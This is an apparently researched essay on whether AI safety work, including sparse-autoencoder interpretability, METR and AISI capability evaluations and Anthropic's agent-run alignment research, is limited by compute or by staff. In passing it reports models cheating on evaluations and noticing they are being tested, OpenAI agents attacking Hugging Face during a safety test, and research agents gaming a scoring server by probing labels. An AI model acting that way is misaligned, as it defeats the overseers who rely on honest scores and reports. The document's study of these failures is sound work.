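Methods and staff time also limit this work. The researchers had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, so more chips without better methods might produce a larger model that no one could interpret. Interpreting each circuit by hand took roughly a day of a researcher's time. They studied three, and covering thousands of behaviors would need a large staff or reliable automation.

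Experiments that retrain an existing model, like Evan Hubinger's work at Anthropic on models with hidden goals, avoid the compute needed to train one from scratch. Researchers rarely publish GPU-hours for such experiments, so Gemma Scope is one of the few large alignment projects whose compute an outsider can estimate.

### Ninety SAEs on two GPUs

Much SAE research needs far less compute. Wang and colleagues, at two universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, trained 30 SAEs on each of three small models, using two Nvidia A800 GPUs. Training all 30 took 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B, 37 hours for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) report the compute used to train single SAEs.

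| Source | SAEs | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 on Gemma 2 2B | 34 A800-hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 on Gemma 2 9B | 120 A800-hours |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | 1 on a language model | about 24 A100-hours |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 1, on 1.5 billion tokens | about 12 H100-hours |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | 1 on Qwen3-1.7B | 116 A100-hours |
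| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | 1 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 A100-hours |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 1 with 131,000 latents, on 8 billion tokens | about 195 TPUv3-hours |

The chips differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The two SAEs in *Teach the Way It Thinks* differ threefold in compute, even though they used the same text and the same ratio of latents to activations on models of similar size. Wang and colleagues used little compute per SAE partly because they trained each one on only 500 million tokens and used dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

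In these small projects, testing takes more computing time than training. Wang and colleagues studied whether SAEs with more understandable latents are also better for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by amplifying a latent as the model generates text. Their steering tests took 15 to 23 hours per SAE. Testing all 90 SAEs one after another would take about 1,600 hours, compared with 114 hours for training. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training 16 SAEs on language models and 35 on synthetic data took about 100 H100-hours in total, while testing intermediate versions took 500 to 650.

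So compute can still limit a university group with two GPUs, but what it limits is the tests the group can run. Wang and colleagues' whole project took about 3,500 GPU-hours at most, on chips slower than an H100. A frontier lab team that wanted to repeat it would run short of researchers or good questions long before it ran out of chips. Interpretability as a field is therefore neither compute-limited nor staff-limited.

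### What small experiments miss

Small experiments can compare methods. In work that did not require a frontier model, Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between interpretability and steering, with a rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Selecting the latents that most changed the model's next word improved steering by an average of 52.5 percent over the best existing selection method, and the gain had almost no relation to interpretability. The absolute scores stayed low, at 0.29 to 0.40 on a scale that runs to 2.

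However, the experiments covered only one layer in each model. Researchers need SAEs at many layers to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer, and Lieberum and colleagues considered a full suite essential for this kind of work. Small dictionaries also leave out rare concepts. Wang and colleagues' dictionaries had about a thousandth as many latents as OpenAI's largest, and even that one missed much of what GPT-4 uses.

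The choice of model may cause the greater loss, because the behaviors that worry alignment researchers most, such as sustained deception, may appear clearly only in models more capable than Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma Scope 2 team gave a similar reason for moving to a newer family of models, which it expected to support the study of more complex behavior. Outsiders can have enough hardware to study much larger models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, used two H200 GPUs, a successor to the H100, to study a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But outsiders cannot study the frontier labs' best models without access to their weights.

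Published suites reduce the loss. Once DeepMind had funded and released Gemma Scope, a student could download an SAE for any layer of the 9B model and start by studying its latents. Time and ideas limit that student's research, although building the suite took a great deal of compute. The benefit lasts as long as the models remain worth studying, and each new model family needs a new suite. If a lab stopped funding suites, outside research would not stop at once, but outsiders would gradually be left studying outdated models.

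### DeepMind's decision on SAE research

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. Seven of the eight people who wrote the March post had also worked on Gemma Scope.

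An outsider could easily mistake such a change for starvation, in which a lab quietly cuts the resource that limits an agenda, because fewer papers appear in either case. Here the team published the experiments behind its decision.

The team had looked for a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get around a model's refusals. The standard tool for detecting harmful intent is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations using labeled examples. A probe that can use the whole activation vector may pick up accidental patterns in those examples. The team reasoned that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents might avoid this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

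The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training set. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents fitted them and handled new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

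The SAE latents did help Smith and colleagues find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which they removed before the comparison. They acknowledged that this may have helped the ordinary probes, but thought they could have found the same differences by simpler means.

The DeepMind team wrote that the probing results alone would not have been enough to change direction. They also cited other groups' disappointing results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models, along with known flaws in SAEs. One of these is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specialized latent activates instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found that simple baselines could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting accidental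 patterns in data. That paper is somewhat weaker support than it seems, because two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned what the main experiment showed. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce sparse probes that handle unfamiliar prompts better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications together, and that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Marks accepted that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts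 should lower their expectations, but his own hopes had been for rougher uses.

Marks's objection weakens the inference from this task to SAEs in general, but not the comparison itself. A method that needs little compute already detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so more compute for SAEs would have added little on that task. It is less clear whether more compute would have helped with other uses. Smith and colleagues wrote that fundamental flaws in SAEs are very hard to tell apart from fixable ones, and the results on GPT-4 suggest that some flaws shrink as dictionaries grow. A team with ten times the budget might have reached a different conclusion about those uses, or might have spent much more to reach the same one.

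Most of the evidence suggests that the team moved away from SAE research for scientific reasons, not for lack of compute. The researchers gave their reasons, said what might bring them back, and named what they would study next: differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. The post can't settle whether managers had also pressed for the change, since the team would have had reasons to leave that out. But nine months later, DeepMind funded Gemma Scope 2, and the team repeated in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on SAEs was no longer a priority. A lab that was quietly withdrawing compute from the agenda would hardly have stored 110 petabytes for it. The team treated SAEs as a finished tool that others could use, and stopped trying to perfect them.

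### SAE research after the decision

Other researchers kept working on SAEs and paid more attention to whether they beat simpler methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies, many of them from 2026, and found that the value of an SAE depends heavily on the task and on what researchers compare it with. In one test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple direction computed from the activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the SAE version. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In other work, SAE classifiers had looked better than ordinary ones partly because the ordinary ones used only the last token of each text. The advantage shrank when researchers gave the ordinary classifiers information from all the tokens.

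Some interpretability measures also proved unreliable. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study that applied SAEs to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, the latents scored similarly to those from trained models, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. This problem also affects the small experiments, which rely on automated scores because people cannot read thousands of latents.

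They advise researchers who already know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned probe, and those who want to control a model's output to try simple directions before training an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers can reuse one set of features to explore many questions, or when SAEs take less compute or are more precise. This advice lowers the demand for compute in some interpretability work without ending the agenda. It also favors shared SAE suites, because a large SAE is easier to justify when hundreds of researchers use it than when one team trains it for a single experiment.

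Researchers also kept trying to fix SAEs with modest hardware. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how many of their 50 most important features different SAEs of the same model shared. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model, standard SAEs shared 4 percent, and SAEs with a modified design shared 95.5 percent. If other groups confirm this, a design change that could be tested on a few rented GPUs will have removed one reason for doubting SAEs.

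## Evaluations and conceptual work that need people and attention

Teams that test models for dangerous abilities have traditionally needed far fewer chips than Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope. They write tasks, time skilled people on them, read transcripts of the model's attempts, and try to get someone to act on the results. The forum post that rated research areas said these evaluations depend mostly on labor, but that is less true of the newest tests, in which a single attempt can run for days.

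### From threat model to tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about and what ability a model would need to cause it. Labs test for the automation of research because a model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous technologies, including more capable AI, before anyone could check the results. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk that it would automate any kind of research and development was therefore very low. This summary comes from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them.

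Choosing such a threshold requires someone who knows what junior researchers do and can judge whether a model that couldn't replace one might still be dangerous, but it requires no compute. Senior staff time limits this step, and later testing won't correct a badly chosen threshold.

The team then writes tasks that require the ability, along with programs that score the answers. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily pass without doing the work, or the scoring program had errors. METR had already tested 33 models on the original suite, and two-fifths of its tasks needed repair or removal.

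Staff time limits task writing too, but some tasks also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one case in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying enough for 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested.

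### Timing people on the tasks

A score means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are, so METR pays skilled people to attempt them. It then fits a curve for the probability p that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

The model's 50 percent time horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log t = a/b. Errors in the human times carry over to the horizon. If every human time were 30 percent too long, the horizon would also be 30 percent too long, because log t would shift by the same amount for every task.

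METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, with measured times for 6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that where reliable times are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from trial runs.

A lack of money is a poor explanation for the gap. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, having three people each spend 8 hours on each of the 26 tasks without timings would take 624 hours and cost $62,400 to $156,000. The true cost would be higher, since many of the tasks take longer and some attempts fail. But METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Engineers who can do a full day's machine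 learning research and have several days to spare are probably scarcer than money.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR estimated the length of a task that no timed test-taker completed. (HCAST is METR's main collection of tasks.) METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, whom the task's writer had to recruit and manage, and it paid both of them more if that number was higher. The writer vouches for both reports but distrusts METR's estimates in general. The writer also suspects that the measured times are too short, because METR mostly cut attempts off at eight hours, let people abandon tasks, and averaged only the successes. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because test-takers know less about a task than a professional doing similar work in a familiar job. Neither METR nor the writer has measured which possible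 error is larger.

### Getting the model's best performance

Evaluators want to know the most a model could do, because a determined user or a later, better setup might reach that level. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Staff build a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its work, and limit how many tokens the model may use.

Skill in this step can replace a lot of compute. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. The choice of scaffold was a main cause.

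On long tasks, however, even a good scaffold needs many tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of higher token limits in *More compute, more capability*. The best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, measured at 80 percent success, rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only by models with 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

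AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with roughly the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time the task takes a skilled person, so doubling the length of a task requires 60 to 100 percent more tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and failure on those tasks may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit, so a team with a constant token allowance measures a smaller part of what each new model can do. AISI has so far checked the relationship only for software and cybersecurity. On a set of medical questions, where the model can't easily test its own answers, extra tokens stopped helping early.

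Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that capping spending on the AI at 1/32 of what a person would cost barely slowed METR's trend in time horizons. AISI's trend over the past year, by contrast, was about 60 percent steeper at the higher token limit. Both findings are compatible with evaluation costs that grow roughly in proportion to task length, because Redwood's cap rises with task length while AISI's was the same for every task.

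### Reading transcripts

Evaluators can't trust a score until someone has looked at how the model got it. METR runs each model about 8 times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. With 228 tasks, that produces about 1,800 transcripts per model. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks, and the transcript of a day-long task takes far longer than that to read.

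Reading transcripts turns up serious problems. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Hugging Face describes a customer-service benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks as originally written. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to notice when someone is evaluating them. A low score may therefore come from a model that recognized the test, and an experienced reader has to decide whether it did. AI agents can sort the transcripts first, but a person still has to judge the doubtful ones.

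### Writing a judgement and acting on it

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Lacking harder tasks, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's review. More compute would not have helped, because the model would have passed the same tests again.

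Checking such a judgement from outside takes a lot of staff time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report published in November 2026. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, so the project occupied about a sixth of them. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary, so readers can't check the result.

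METR does many such assessments at once. Its *Featured Research* includes five published between early May and late September 2026, among them a joint risk report on several companies, tests of two new models, and an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. When a lab breaks up its own evaluation team, it also loses people who know which results to distrust.

Leaders then have to decide whether to release the model, and their attention is the limit at this stage. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review could not have delayed that model's release. Outside evaluators also have no power to delay releases. They depend on labs to give them access voluntarily, and as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to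 its premises and researchers, which may get their findings to decision-makers sooner, but the company decides how long the arrangement lasts.

### Shrinking time before release

Evaluators have also lost time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, while testers of its newer model o3 had only days. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The comparison is rough, since six months may cover all of OpenAI's work on GPT-4, while the figure for o3 is what individual testers had. In July 2026, Axios heard the same complaint about the industry more broadly, with some testers getting days where they had once had weeks.

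Axios also found that testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it. Together, the cap and the short testing window limit how much compute evaluators can use. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 78 cybersecurity tasks 8 times each in five days. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the tests need at most 1.6 billion tokens, or about 3,600 a second. At 50 million tokens per attempt, they need up to 31 billion, or about 72,000 a second. Even an evaluator with plenty of money may have to choose the lower token limit, which in AISI's tests cut the best models' time horizon from 14 hours to 2.

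The lab's executives create this shortage, which resembles a lack of compute, by setting both the release date and the speed cap. They could relieve it by starting tests earlier or giving testers more of the lab's chips. Chan told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from testing being voluntary.

### What long runs cost

Epoch AI has published unusually detailed costs for long agent runs on a mathematics benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark isn't a safety test, but a model works on it much as it would on a long research task. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems, all unsolved and associated with Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours of work. A program checked the proofs, so scoring didn't require anyone to read transcripts.

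OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in a run that cost about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more. The total cost of all attempts passed $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,500, and nearly all the rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Finding a model's limit is expensive because, as Epoch AI found, the evaluator can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed.

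Other benchmarks test the ability to do AI research, the dangerous capability discussed in Anthropic's risk report. Hugging Face collected the costs of these benchmarks, converting GPU time to dollars at $2.50 per H100-hour.

| Evaluation | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (METR) | one agent, 7 research engineering tasks, once | $140–840 |
| MLE-bench (OpenAI) | one agent, 75 machine learning competitions, once | about $5,500 |
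| PaperBench (OpenAI) | one agent replicating 20 research papers, once | about $9,500 |
| PaperBench | the same, 8 times | about $76,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 general benchmarks, once | about $40,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | the same, 8 times | about $320,000 |

Evaluators repeat agent tests because an agent's results vary from run to run. On the customer-service benchmark with the airline tasks, performance could fall from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in every one of eight runs. Agent tests also need compute that is harder to reduce than for older tests made of fixed questions, where researchers could cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the largest published reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and Hugging Face found no general way to reduce compute for tests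 in which the agent trains models.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the cost of thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year. He argued that it was still worth paying early, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold annually. A task that a model can do for $1,000 today might cost about $1 to $111 next year, when far more people could afford it.

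### Whether staff still limit evaluations

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR struggled to hire researchers even though it had raised substantial funding, and that the problem was talent more than money. METR had about 35 people at the time and its current job postings list salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's report on the interview. In a fundraising post, where she might have been expected to name money, Barnes called growing the team the "central constraint" on METR's research, though she added that fundraising partly limited recruitment because labs pay so much. At the top advertised salary, METR's 44 researcher-weeks at Anthropic would cost about $425,000, nearly twice what Epoch AI spent on all its Erdős attempts.

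METR is unusual because AI companies give it free tokens. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April 2026 that the major companies provide computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. METR therefore doesn't pay full price for compute, though its access depends on the companies it assesses. University groups pay for their own compute. Because many groups could not afford to run the full PaperBench, OpenAI built a cheaper version in which agents write code but nobody runs it.

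A more exact test, based on the definition of a binding input, is to ask what an evaluation team would gain at each step with ten times as much compute.

| Step | Limiting input | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Senior staff | None |
| Writing tasks | Staff, sometimes money for materials | Small, through more trial runs |
| Timing people | Skilled contractors | None |
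| Best performance, short tasks | Staff | Small |
| Best performance, long tasks | Compute and access | Large |
| Reading transcripts | Staff | Negative, if it only adds transcripts |
| Judgement | Senior staff | Some, through more reliable scores |
| Decision | Leadership attention | None |

Running the model is the only step of an evaluation that is clearly compute-bound, but it now affects the result more than it used to. Evaluations built from short tasks are still headcount-bound. In a test of week-long autonomous work, however, even a team with excellent staff will underestimate what the model can do if its token allowance is small. A larger allowance doesn't remove the team's other limits. AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, can run its longest tests at very large budgets partly because it also has people to build them.

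### Conceptual work

Conceptual researchers produce threat models like the one above, theory, and safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's section on automated research is much like a safety case. It uses evidence about what Opus 4.6 can do to support the claim about entry-level researchers, and uses that claim to support a conclusion about catastrophic risk. A reader can accept the evidence and still doubt that the claim supports the conclusion, because a model that can't replace a junior employee might speed up a dangerous project by doing part of the work.

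METR (2026) reviewed the argument from outside, then published an updated review that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It promised a further review if the revised report differed significantly from what it expected. The work needed a few people who understood both the model and the argument, and someone at Anthropic with the time and authority to change the report.

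METR prototyped a policy under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. According to METR, many AI developers have since adopted policies based on it. Writing the idea down took little compute, and it mattered because executives adopted it.

Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, as saying that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. That same month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, evaluators should start testing while a model is still in training, which requires a lab to give them access to an unfinished model and be prepared to interrupt an expensive training run.

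Conceptual work uses few chips, but salaries can make it expensive. OpenAI advertised a post on its Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from its models, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The advertisement described the work as reasoning about problems that may not exist yet. At Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 per H100-hour, the top salary would rent about 178,000 H100-hours, roughly five times the estimate for training Gemma Scope. OpenAI also wanted the new hire to defend models against tampered training data, build tools for interpreting their reasoning, and track how much of the company's research AI systems were doing. These duties give other teams a reason to consult the researcher this year. Managers have no such reason to make time for someone working only on theory,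 because a result about how to define control may not affect any release for years.

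## When AI agents do the research work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to try next. When agents write the code and run the experiments, the lab pays for compute instead of salaries to get that work done. A research agenda that was limited by staff can then become limited by compute, even though its goal and methods stay the same.

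Team B, as before, has 8 researchers, 20 GPUs and enough staff for 2 projects a month. If agents took over three of the four researcher-months in each project, the researchers could handle 8 projects a month. But if running the agents raised each project's compute from 5 GPU-months to 6, the team would have enough GPUs for only 3.3. Output would rise by two thirds, and compute would replace staff as the limit.

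Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of how far this substitution can go. It also sells the models that it tested.

### An experiment on weak supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising models smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels alone. The score is the share of the lost performance that the larger model recovers:

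performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, sent its predictions to a server that returned a score, and posted its findings to a shared forum.

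One of the researchers, Jan Leike, had resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team two years earlier. The group described alignment research as limited by staff, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and presented the agents as a tool that "turns compute into alignment progress."

The methods did not always work on new tasks or in production training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, gives the best method's scores on new tasks as 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that their simple way of reading out the model's judgments was partly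 responsible, and they had tested only one idea.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In other work, Anthropic had already tried using agents to fix specific safety problems. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, gaming a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

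For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and read one another's results. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

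The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. General ability declined somewhat, with scores on an instruction-following test falling for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These declines passed the study's check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect little except very large drops.

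To compare the agents with humans, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and people could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which biases it upward. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 percent, but the first figure averages the final results of several runs and the second averages six people's untested proposals. The agents' best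 method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic prefers to read the results as support for a workflow in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is somewhat more capable than Sonnet 5. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap on Petri, an automated audit of model behavior, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimizing for the Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that the audit misses.

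### What an agent-hour costs

The weak-supervision experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour, which Anthropic gives as $22. The August study reports roughly $4 an hour for its agents, compared with the $150 an hour paid to its human researchers. The two agent rates aren't comparable, because the $4 covers only running the language model that does the research, while the $22 also includes the experiments' training compute.

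A full August run would cost roughly $1,150, excluding the literature survey and scoring, which is close to the $1,200 cost of eight hours of one researcher's time. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, or $960 at $4 per hour. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, which adds about $190 at the $2.50 per H100-hour that Hugging Face used, though an H200 would cost more.

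In the weak-supervision experiment, the agents cost slightly more than two people working eight hours a day for seven days, which would come to $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents got a far better result, but the money would come out of a different budget. The top salary of $445,000 that OpenAI advertised for its Preparedness post would pay for about 25 repeats of the experiment.

Compute quickly becomes the limit as the number of agents grows. Wen and colleagues suggest that running thousands of agents in parallel could compress months of research into hours. A thousand agents at $22.50 an hour would cost $540,000 a day. That is about 1 percent of Anthropic's average daily compute bill in the first half of 2026, so the company could afford it, but a single team would need the executives' approval. Dollar prices may understate the cost to a lab without enough chips to meet customer demand,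 since every agent-hour uses capacity it could have sold.

Cheap research also depends on experiments that need little compute. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took eight GPUs for two days, 150 attempts would need about 58,000 GPU-hours instead of 75. That is more than the estimate for Gemma Scope, and the agents would be a small part of the total cost.

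### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of all its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5.

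Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26 percent figure also isn't specific to alignment. The closest evidence is that safety work took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-run research in a sample week in July, twice its share of research compute overall. Alignment teams at Anthropic may therefore rely on agents at least as much as other teams do, though compute is a poor guide to how many people are involved.

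Outside checks have not settled how much the agents speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the rough estimate that the pace doubled, says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant.

Agents have more clearly become a large part of the workforce. About 30,000 were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, compared with about 5,300 employees. At $4 an hour each, they would cost about $120,000 an hour, or nearly $90 million a month.

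### What still needs people

When agents speed up part of a project, the remaining human work limits the whole. Amdahl's law gives the limit:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents take over, and s is how many times faster they do it. For team B, p is 0.75, so agents ten times as fast as people would make a project about 3 times as fast, and infinitely fast agents would make it 4 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that Anthropic had run into this problem, with people's review of code becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

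Research results need the same checking. The agents in the weak-supervision study found ways to score well without solving the problem. One ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed one prediction at a time to learn the correct labels from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. By August the safeguards were stronger, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating, mostly because agents had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. Across Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and pass about 50 to people.

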